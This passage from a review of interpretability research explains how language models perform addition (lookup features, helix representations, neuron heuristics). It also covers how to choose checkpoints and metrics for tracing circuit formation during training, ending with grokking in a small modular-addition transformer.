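The model needs the lookup features as an intermediate step because a feature that receives input directly from the two numbers cannot detect every pair with a given sum. Such a feature adds up what it receives from each number and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. To detect every sum equal to 5, it would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The two wrong pairs use the same four contributions as the two correct ones, so if both correct totals pass the threshold, at least one of the wrong totals must pass too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. A feature that detects one particular pair of digits avoids it, and later features can combine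 several such pairs.

The researchers tested the paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, which is what one would get by keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact answers. Suppressing the size features weakened the size path and left the last-digit path alone. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate. They are weaker evidence that the model stores a separate entry for 6 and 9, because that entry is a transcoder feature.

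### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how models represent single numbers. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for periodic patterns in the residual stream after the first layer. The strongest rapidly repeating patterns had periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, there was also a direction along which the activations grew almost in a straight line. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10, and modelled the activation for a number a as

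helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The bracket holds nine values, and the matrix C maps them into the residual stream. A line combined with one circle gives an ordinary helix, and here the line is combined with four circles. The periodic parts are called Fourier features. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that such features were critical for addition in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on arithmetic, and they had preliminary evidence for them in larger models without fine-tuning.

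To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles, as when moving the hand of a clock:

| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

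The circle of 100 alone would give the last two digits if the model could read the angle exactly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle of 10, so the smaller circles may protect against small errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark did a preliminary test of this idea by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and adding positions along it. The line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but this method solved fewer than 20 percent of the sums with answers below 100, while GPT-J itself solved more than 80 percent.

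There is strong evidence that the model uses the helix to represent the numbers being added. In runs where the first number was wrong, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activation with the one the helix predicts for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by an average of 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activation for the right number. A general-purpose summary of the activation with the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order didn't have this effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

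A helix for the sum also fitted GPT-J's activations at the equals sign well. MLP layers 14 to 18 (counting from 0) mostly read the helices of the two numbers, and their outputs increasingly resembled the helix of the sum. Layers 19 to 27 mostly read the sum and raised the logit of the answer. About 1 percent of the neurons were enough to solve 80 percent of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about three quarters of the performance it had with the real inputs.

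What they could not isolate is the rotation itself. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

With the angles on the circle of 10, this gives (−0.809 × 0.809) − (−0.588 × −0.588) = −1, which is the cosine of 180°. But the researchers observed only the inputs and outputs of this step. The helix for the sum had a weaker causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

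GPT-J's mistakes fit the idea that it handles the last digit separately from the size of the answer. About 74 percent of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, and numbers that differ by 10, such as 85 and 95, fall at the same point on each of the circles of 2, 5 and 10. A failure to carry could also explain these errors, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

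### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons. In Llama3-8B, they achieved high faithfulness by keeping about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, roughly 1.5 percent of each layer's neurons. The important neurons differed between operations, so they studied a separate set of 3,200 for each operation (200 neurons in each of 16 layers).

An operand plot shows when a neuron is active. To find out how the neuron affects the answer, the researchers converted the vector it adds to the residual stream into logits for the number tokens. One neuron in layer 31 responds to sums around 250, and the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259. A neuron in layer 17 responds when either number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Nine of the ten numbers it promotes most end in 2, and so leave the same remainder. This neuron therefore seems to pass on a property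 of the numbers being added, which later layers can use, instead of promoting their sum.

The researchers then sorted the neurons automatically, using a list of rules drawn up from the plots. A rule could concern the range, the remainder or the digits of either number or of the result, or require the two numbers to be equal. (Division had one extra type.) The procedure for each neuron and rule was:

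1. List the k prompts that satisfy the rule.
2. Find the k prompts on which the neuron is most active. If the neuron should promote the answer directly, multiply its activation by the logit it gives the right answer.
3. Divide the number of prompts on both lists by k, and accept the rule if the result is at least 0.6.

On the grid from 0 to 99, "sum ends in 5" applies to 1,000 prompts. If 700 of the neuron's top 1,000 prompts have such a sum, the neuron scores 0.7 and passes.

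The researchers matched 91 percent of the neurons to at least one rule this way, but the threshold of 0.6 is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron with random activations has an expected score equal to the share of prompts that satisfy the rule, which is 0.1 for "sum ends in 5" but 0.5 for "first number is even". A match with a narrow rule is therefore better evidence than a match with a broad one.

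Ablating all the neurons that followed a given rule lowered accuracy on prompts that satisfied the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. The model still solved many of the matching prompts because several rules support each answer. In a second experiment, removing neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules that didn't apply.

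The bag of rules can also fail when many of its rules apply to a prompt. On average, Llama3-8B had more matching neurons on prompts it got wrong than on prompts it got right, but together those neurons supported the right answer slightly less. Counting matching neurons is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their contribution.

### Other wordings and longer numbers

A circuit found with bare sums might not be the one a model uses when sums appear in word problems or code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They gave each model the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the important neurons separately for each format. The three sets overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition, keeping only the shared neurons in the later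 MLP layers preserved nearly all the faithfulness, provided the shared set was large enough. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed faithfulness, while removing random neurons had little effect. The experiments left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they do not show that the models extract numbers from word problems and from code in the same way.

Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97 percent of the addition failures. They conclude that most failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit. But the successful run had already computed the answer, and many of these neurons help output it, so copying their activations could correct the output regardless of what had gone wrong earlier.

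Haiku also uses one of its lookup features outside arithmetic prompts. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 is active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can predict the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changes the predicted year to 1998.

The length of the numbers may matter more than the wording. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) patched the attention heads of Google's Gemma-2-2B on sums of numbers with one to eight digits. The pattern of important heads differed between sums of equal-length numbers, sums with one single-digit number, and other sums. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the model switching between algorithms. They call the switches phase transitions, although they compared different tasks in a finished model, not different points in training.

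Their experiment cannot show whether the arithmetic itself changes, because they didn't patch the MLP layers, which do most of the adding in the other models. Gemma 2 also splits numbers into single digits, so its heads must collect information from more positions as numbers get longer. This alone could change which heads matter. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore use numbers of the same length.

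### Do the accounts conflict?

For many individual neurons, there is no conflict. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 is an entry in a table, but it is also a periodic function of the sum. Three of the helix's waves and a threshold are enough to build it. If s is the sum, let

w(s) = cos(2π(s − 5)/10) + cos(2π(s − 5)/5) + cos(2π(s − 5)/2)

| Last digit of s | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
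|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w(s) | 3.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | −2.12 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

With a threshold of 1, the neuron is active only when the last digit is 5. Its operand plot has diagonal lines ten squares apart, whether we describe the neuron as following a rule or as combining waves.

The descriptions only partly match. Ameisen and colleagues found that some important features resembled the neurons in GPT-J, but others, such as features for numbers beginning with 9, did not fit the helix's waves. Nikankin and colleagues also treat Fourier features as one part of a larger mechanism. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the rules describe what neurons detect in that representation, so both can be correct within their scope.

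The real disagreement is about how the model combines the two numbers. It could use rotation, which applies one general operation to every pair of digits, or a lookup table, which has separate machinery for 6 and 9, for 7 and 9, and so on. Neither study of neurons settles this. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation, and Nikankin and colleagues could not identify neurons for specific pairs because their list of rules had none for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". Only the attribution graphs contain entries for specific pairs of digits.

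Those entries may come from the transcoder. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not for keeping similar numbers close together. It could therefore replace one smooth operation on a helix with many separate features, only a few of which are active on any prompt. The output would be right every time, but the features would not show the operation common to all the prompts.

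The neuron results only partly resolve this. Nikankin and colleagues found rule-like units without using a transcoder, so the appearance of separate rules does not always come from the transcoder. But many of those rules concern the sum or one of the numbers being added, and a model that adds by rotating a helix could have them too.

Each graph covers only one prompt, so it also cannot directly show an operation that works for any two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking for one by merging graphs from many prompts, or by training replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs.

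Interventions in a single model could test more directly whether it adds by rotation or with a table. A researcher could move the first number to a point halfway between 6 and 7 on the circle of 10. If the model rotates, its representation of the sum should also move about halfway to the next digit. If it uses a table, the result should depend on which entries become active. The researcher could also remove the neurons that matter most for 6 and 9. With a table, the damage should stay largely within sums with those last digits, while with rotation it should spread to others.

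Checkpoints offer another way to test whether a model adds with a lookup table or a general rotation. A model could learn a table one pair of digits at a time, whereas learning a rotation should improve its answers on many pairs at once. A model could also combine the two, especially since different models may add differently.

### What to look for at a checkpoint

A researcher doesn't have to settle this dispute before tracking the circuit, because several signs of it can be measured under either account:

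| Sign | Test | Result in a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| A few heads carry the numbers to the equals sign | Ablate the other heads and measure faithfulness | 0.97 with six heads in Llama3-8B (Nikankin and colleagues) |
| The model stores numbers as waves | Replace a number's activation with the fitted helix | Logit rises by 7.21, against 8.34 for the real activation, in GPT-J (Kantamneni and Tegmark) |
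| The answer is present at the equals sign | Train a linear classifier at each layer | Over 50 percent accurate from layer 19, with a peak of 92 percent, in Llama-3-8B (Naganna and colleagues) |
| Neurons follow simple rules | Compare their operand plots with a list of rules | 91 percent match in Llama3-8B (Nikankin and colleagues) |
| Those neurons contribute to the answer | Remove the neurons for a rule that applies | Accuracy falls by 29 points on average in Llama3-8B (Nikankin and colleagues) |
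| The model gets the last digit right before the whole number | Compare wrong answers with the right ones | 74 percent of wrong numbers are off by exactly 10 in GPT-J (Kantamneni and Tegmark) |

Some of these signs could appear without a working addition circuit. GPT-J also uses the helix for subtraction and other number tasks, so a checkpoint might represent numbers as a helix before it can add. A classifier can find information that the model never uses. Ablation and patching are stronger tests if the researcher compares the results with a control, such as random neurons or a helix fitted to scrambled numbers.

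The prompts also have to stay the same across checkpoints. GPT-J solved 80.5 percent of sums when Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added an instruction to output only a number, but 23 percent when Nikankin and colleagues used bare sums with numbers up to 300. Both tests used the same weights, so a similar difference between two checkpoints could come entirely from the prompts.

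## Choosing the training run, the checkpoints and the measure of performance

Most of the evidence on how language models add comes from GPT-J and Llama 3, but neither suits a study of how circuits form during training. Meta released Llama 3 only as a finished model, and GPT-J lacks frequent checkpoints. A researcher needs a run with published checkpoints, known training data and a model that eventually learns to add, and few public runs have all three.

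### Public training runs

The *Pythia* models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) have the most controlled training runs. All eight model sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, and a tool provided with them reconstructs every batch. A researcher can therefore count how often a number such as 59 had appeared before any given checkpoint.

The Allen Institute for AI has released the data and checkpoints of two newer model families, OLMo 2 (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*) and OLMo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 3 and the multilingual model Apertus-8B to find out when models begin to represent traits such as sycophancy.

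| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Tokens in the run | Checkpoints | Changes of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | Every 2.1 billion tokens, plus ten in the first 1.1 billion | None, but one version repeats its data after 207 billion tokens |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million, ten runs each | 300 billion | As for Pythia | None |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4 to 6.6 trillion | Thousands across the family | More maths in a final stage |
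| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion | About every 4 billion tokens (7B) | More maths and code, then long documents |
| Apertus | 8 billion | 15 trillion | About every 210 billion tokens | A separate late stage |

LLM360, another open project, offers the 7-billion-parameter models Amber, trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on much more code. Comparing them helps to check whether a finding depends on the training data.

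The first checkpoint after the start of training comes at about 2 million tokens in Pythia and 210 billion in Apertus. Although 210 billion tokens is only 1.4 percent of the Apertus run, it would be 70 percent of Pythia's. Even OLMo 3's public checkpoints start too late for some questions. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found that Pythia models begin to favour correct word forms by about 100 million tokens, and OLMo 3 has no public checkpoint from that period.

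A single run also can't show which events happened by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine extra runs at each of five model sizes. The main phases of learning came at similar times across runs, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers in final accuracy. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training. Each new run changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, so comparing the runs cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

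The repeated runs cover only small models, which can barely add. Biderman and colleagues tested Pythia on sums of a number up to 99 and a number up to 50. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters did poorly even late in training and with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt.

A small transformer trained only on sums can add accurately, and a researcher can save it at any step, repeat the run with many random seeds, and change one thing at a time. By comparison, the base version of OLMo 3 32B took about 47 days to train on up to 1,024 processors. But a language model also uses its neurons and attention heads for other tasks, so the addition circuit may form differently in a model trained only on sums. The small model is therefore best for testing causes, after which researchers can use the public training runs to check whether the results carry over.

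### Spacing the checkpoints

Early in training, a model may change more in 1,000 steps than it later does in 50,000. Researchers therefore often space checkpoints logarithmically, with each one at a fixed multiple of the step before, as in Pythia's steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. To cover a run from step a to step b with n checkpoints, the multiple is

r = (b / a)^(1 / (n − 1))

If 18 checkpoints run from step 1 to step 143,000 with a constant ratio between them, each comes at about twice the step of the one before, so any change can be dated to within a factor of two. Evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 8,400 steps apart. Several kinds of circuit in Pythia, including induction heads, appear between steps 1,000 and 5,000, which would fall between the first two evenly spaced checkpoints.

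Logarithmic spacing gives less detail late in the run. If each checkpoint comes at twice the step number of the one before, the last gap covers half of training. Compute also limits how many checkpoints a study can analyse. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, used all 154 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model but only 20 for the larger ones.

A change that falls between two neighbouring checkpoints looks like a jump, whether it took ten steps or the whole interval. The interval gives an upper limit on how long the change took, but no lower limit. For example, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* measures the share of heads that attend mostly to the first token of a text. In OLMo 1B, this share rose from 7.4 percent at 117 billion tokens to 70.3 percent at 264 billion, the next checkpoint sampled. The paper calls this a sharp phase transition,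 but acknowledges that different checkpoint spacing could make the change look sharper or smoother.

In OLMoE, the share rose from 3.5 percent at 20 billion tokens to 42.2 percent at 104 billion. The paper calls this rise gradual, but it averaged 0.46 percentage points per billion tokens, slightly faster than OLMo's 0.43. OLMo's rise is steeper only on a logarithmic axis, at 54 points per doubling of tokens compared with OLMoE's 16. These averages don't show how fast the share changed within each interval.

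### From a coarse sweep to a dense one

A practical search goes from coarse to fine:

1. Score about 20 logarithmically spaced checkpoints, and add the ones on either side of every known change in the data.
2. Find the interval where the score changes by more than its measurement error. For an accuracy p on n randomly chosen sums, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), or 2.2 percentage points when p is 0.5 and n is 500.
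3. Score every published checkpoint in that interval and a few on each side.
4. If most of the change still falls between two neighbours, resume training from the earlier one and save the model more often.

Repeatedly halving the interval would take fewer tests, but it works only if performance never falls. In PolyPythias, accuracy on the tests dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size except the largest. Halving could miss such a dip.

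Resuming a run requires the weights, the original data order, the learning rate (which sets the overall size of the updates) and the optimizer state (running averages used to determine the size of each update). Biderman and colleagues resumed Pythia's training to study gender bias. They went back to a point 21 billion tokens before the end and repeated the rest of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. To look more closely at a change that occurred in the original run, a researcher would keep the data the same and save checkpoints more often. Saving every 20 steps would divide the gap between two Pythia checkpoints into 50 parts of about 42 million tokens each. The repeated stretch should end with nearly the same score as the published checkpoint, because a different score would mean that training had followed a different path.

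### When the data change late in the run

Many recent models have a short second stage of training, called mid-training, on a different mixture of text. OLMo 2's developers included synthetic maths problems and 11 million tokens of basic calculations such as "77 * 14 = 1078" in this stage because the models were bad at maths. The stage lasted 50 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the run, and raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 3.3 to 43.8. On a graph of the whole run, the ability would seem to emerge spontaneously after 4 trillion tokens of very little progress, even though it followed a deliberate change in the training data.

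*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes mid-training as combining the new data mixture with a falling learning rate, so either could be responsible for a change in performance. Walsh and colleagues separated the two in the 7-billion-parameter model, which started with a score of 28.5 on 200 GSM8K problems. When they lowered the learning rate but kept the original mixture, the model scored 27.0. With better web text and added maths, it scored 52.0, so the improvement came from the data.

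The effect can also be fast. In a smaller trial, training on 576 million tokens of mixed maths and web text raised the same model's score to 63.5. That is about 140 steps at the pretraining batch size, so the rise would look like a single jump even with checkpoints every 4 billion tokens.

A model may score higher on word problems because it has learned how to set out a solution, rather than because it has a new addition circuit. Training on synthetic problems with solutions written as code left the score at 25.0, while training on a version rewritten as ordinary text raised it to 65.5, though the second trial also used about twice as many tokens. Bare sums are a more direct test, and OLMo 2 1B also improves on those late in its run.

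A final model may not be a checkpoint from any single training run. The finished OLMo 2 models with 7 billion or more parameters, for example, average the weights of three or four mid-training runs that began from the same checkpoint. If a graph of training ends with one of these models, its last point doesn't correspond to a training step. The 1-billion-parameter model doesn't have this problem because its developers ran mid-training only once.

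Researchers should mark every change in the training data on their graphs. To claim that an ability would have appeared without the change, they need a control run that continues with the old data mixture.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is exact-match accuracy, the share of sums for which the model's whole answer is right. It measures what a user would care about, but it can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, with arithmetic as one of its main examples. The same reasoning applies to a single model during training.

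Suppose an answer has five digits, and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵:

| Accuracy per digit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole answer | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Natural logarithm of that accuracy | −3.5 | −2.6 | −1.8 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Suppose per-digit accuracy p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9. If errors on different digits were independent, accuracy on a whole five-digit answer would be p⁵, which rises from about 0.03 to 0.59. The logarithm of whole-answer accuracy rises much more evenly. Real errors are not independent, because one missed carry can spoil several digits, so the true curve will usually be less steep than p⁵.

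Small test sets make the problem worse, because a model that gets one sum in 1,000 right has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 sums. Developers face the same difficulty when they compare small models that perform at chance, and Ettinger and colleagues built substitute measures for such comparisons.

Accuracy has a threshold even when the answer is one token, because the answer counts as right only if the correct token is the most probable. If the correct answer is "95" and the model gives it a probability of 0.30 but gives "94" a probability of 0.31, the model gets the sum wrong. Raising the probability of "95" by 0.02 makes it right. If many sums cross this threshold together, accuracy jumps even though the probabilities have barely changed.

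The log-probability of the right answer avoids these thresholds. For an answer made of several tokens, it is the sum

log P(answer) = log P(first token) + log P(second token, given the first) + …

The researcher supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues point out that the test also needs a closing token. If every digit is a token, a model that predicts "950" also gives a high probability to "9" followed by "5", so when the correct answer is "95", the test should include the full stop or line break after it.

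The log-probability of the right answer can rise without any progress in addition. A model that gives the right answer, "95", a probability of 0.00001 may learn only that a number below 200 comes next. If it spreads its probability evenly over those numbers, "95" gets 0.005, and its log-probability has risen by 6.2. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all plausible numbers.

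Per-digit loss is −log P(correct digit), calculated separately for the units, tens and so on. It can show that a model has learned last digits but not carrying. The other two scores can hide this difference because each combines all the digits into one number. Accuracy is still the best evidence that the model can add, but the continuous scores are better for finding when it began to improve.

One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that some continuous measures also change abruptly. Wang and colleagues found that token loss fell in steps, even though loss has no threshold for a correct answer. In Pythia 1B, the attention of one induction head to the token it should copy rose from 4 times a baseline to 172 times between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, although no checkpoint in between was sampled. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument shows that a jump in accuracy is weak evidence of a sudden internal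 change, but it doesn't show that sudden changes never happen. Finding out whether one happened takes further tests on the model's internals.

The order in which models appear to learn tasks also depends on how "learned" is defined. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the order in which models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families learned 91 simple tasks. With a fixed accuracy threshold, the orders agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The agreement didn't hold when the threshold was a share of each model's own best score. If one model peaks at 90 percent and another at 20 percent, a threshold of half the best score is 45 percent for the first and 10 percent for the second.

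### Which sums the tokenizer allows

The tokenizer determines which sums have a one-token answer and so give a clean test. OLMo 2 uses the tokenizer developed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which splits numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left. Any sum of two numbers below 100 therefore has a one-token answer, but 1095 becomes "109" and "5". The space before a number is a separate token, so the prompt must end with that space for the next token to be the answer.

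Pythia's tokenizer instead merges character strings that were common in its training text. A long number may be one token while the next number is two, so the researcher has to check how every number and answer is tokenized. For comparing Pythia with OLMo 2, it is safest to use sums whose numbers and answers are single tokens in both.

A researcher can score each digit separately even when the model gives its answer as a single token. To find the probability that the model has the last digit of 36 + 59 right, the researcher adds its probabilities for 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195, then divides by its total probability for all numbers from 0 to 198. If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the model writes the 9 of "95" first. To get this digit right, it must already have worked out the carry from 6 + 9, so an error in the first digit may come from the units column.

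## A circuit followed from start to finish: addition in small transformers

Researchers still disagree about how language models add, so they cannot say exactly how much of the addition circuit exists at an early checkpoint. A small transformer trained only on sums is simple enough for them to work out its whole algorithm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm of one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), then measured how far the circuit had formed at earlier checkpoints. Nanda and Lieberum had published a first version of the analysis online as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022).

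### A long delay before the network generalises

The network does modular addition. It adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, so the answer is 17. The input has three tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign), and the network predicts the answer at the equals sign. It has a single layer with 4 attention heads and 512 MLP neurons.

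There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. Each training step was a full pass through the training data, or epoch, and the run lasted 40,000 epochs.

The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. It rose to nearly 100 percent only after around 10,000 epochs. This delayed jump is an example of grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. The accuracy curves alone make it look as if the network made no progress for thousands of epochs and then learned the rule all at once.

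### The Fourier algorithm

The finished network represents each number as a point on several circles, much as GPT-J does with its helix. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113. The numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle once if k is 1 and 14 times if k is 14. This network relied on five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of them, it carries out these steps:

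1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights calculate

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
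4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. In step 3, this happens when c equals a + b. It also happens when c is 113 less than a + b, because 113 × w is k full turns, so the wrap-around needs no separate step.

Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer, so the output weights can store them. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do part of this, since a head's output is an attention weight multiplied by a vector from another position. In two of the four heads, both factors were waves of the same frequency. Most MLP neurons also computed something close to a product of waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products and sums of waves at one frequency explained over 85 percent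 of the variation in their activations.

Ablations support this description. The output weights read almost entirely from ten directions in the MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed those directions, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept only those directions, the loss halved, so the rest of the MLP's output was slightly harmful.

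### A sum worked by hand

The same algorithm works on a clock with seven hours, where 5 + 4 = 9 gives 2. With frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 360° / 7 = 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Step 2 then gives

cos = (−0.223 × −0.901) − (−0.975 × −0.434) = −0.223

sin = (−0.975 × −0.901) + (−0.223 × −0.434) = 0.975

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the angle of the number 2. Steps 3 and 4 score each possible answer:

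| Frequency | Answer 2 (correct) | Answers 1 and 3 | Answers 0 and 4 | Answers 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Total | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, but the pair of wrong answers with the next-highest score differs for each frequency. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer leads by 0.38. Adding the scores from all three frequencies increases the lead to 3.5, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at the others.

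With 113 numbers, a single frequency is much less reliable, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. For frequency 14, the answers 8 above and 8 below the correct one get this score. For frequency 35, the same two answers score −0.990. If all five key frequencies had equal weight, each of these answers would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

### Restricted and excluded loss

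Knowing the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for its output at earlier checkpoints. They used a Fourier transform to rewrite the logits for all 12,769 inputs as a sum of waves in a and b. They could then delete some of the waves, convert the rest back into logits and calculate the loss. This gave them two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the waves cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies remain. It is low if the Fourier circuit can give the right answers alone.
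- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when everything except the key frequencies remains. It is low if the network can answer those pairs without the circuit.

Both are progress measures, computed from a known mechanism to show how far it has developed. They apply the same logic as faithfulness and completeness, which compare a circuit alone with the model without it. Excluded loss can separate the two solutions because memorised answers don't follow a regular wave. They are spread over all the frequencies, so deleting five frequencies does little damage.

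### Three stages

The two measures change at different times, and Nanda and colleagues used them to divide training into three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

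Excluded loss, which is measured on the training pairs after deleting the key frequencies, gives the clearest evidence of change that the training loss doesn't show. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training loss stayed flat while excluded loss rose. The network was starting to calculate answers it had previously memorised.

Test accuracy jumped well after the circuit formed, because the memorised answers were still interfering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for one test pair the circuit favours the correct answer over a particular wrong answer by 4. The weights that store the training answers were not fitted to this pair, and they happen to favour the wrong answer by 9, so the wrong answer leads by 5. If the circuit's contribution grows to 7 and the interference shrinks to 5, the correct answer leads by 2. Both changes can be gradual, but accuracy jumps if the correct answer takes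 the lead for many pairs at about the same time.

Restricted loss is measured on an edited network, so a low value doesn't show that the intact network already relies on the circuit. The combination of low restricted loss and rising excluded loss makes the case convincing. The same three stages appeared in four more runs with different random seeds. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later stages came at different times.

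*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied both measures to networks that learned group operations other than modular addition. Test performance again improved during cleanup, after restricted loss had started to fall.

### What weight decay does

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, it removed 0.1 percent per epoch, so a weight that no longer helped lower the loss would halve in about 700 epochs. A weight therefore persists only if gradient updates from the training loss continually offset the decay.

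This favours the Fourier circuit over memorisation. Memorising takes more weight for every additional training pair, while the circuit handles all pairs with the same few waves, so it can reach the same training loss with smaller weights. As this explanation predicts, the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly while the circuit formed and then sharply during cleanup.

Changing the amount of training data tests the explanation further. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60 percent of the pairs or more, memorising had no early advantage and the network generalised immediately. With 30 to 50 percent, it generalised after a delay, and with 10 or 20 percent it still had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. On a clock with 53 hours, 30 percent of the pairs is about 840, which a network can memorise easily. Networks trained on those pairs never generalised with the original weight decay, but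 did when it was five times as strong.

Without weight decay, the main network did not generalise and its excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit apparently never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produced grokking.

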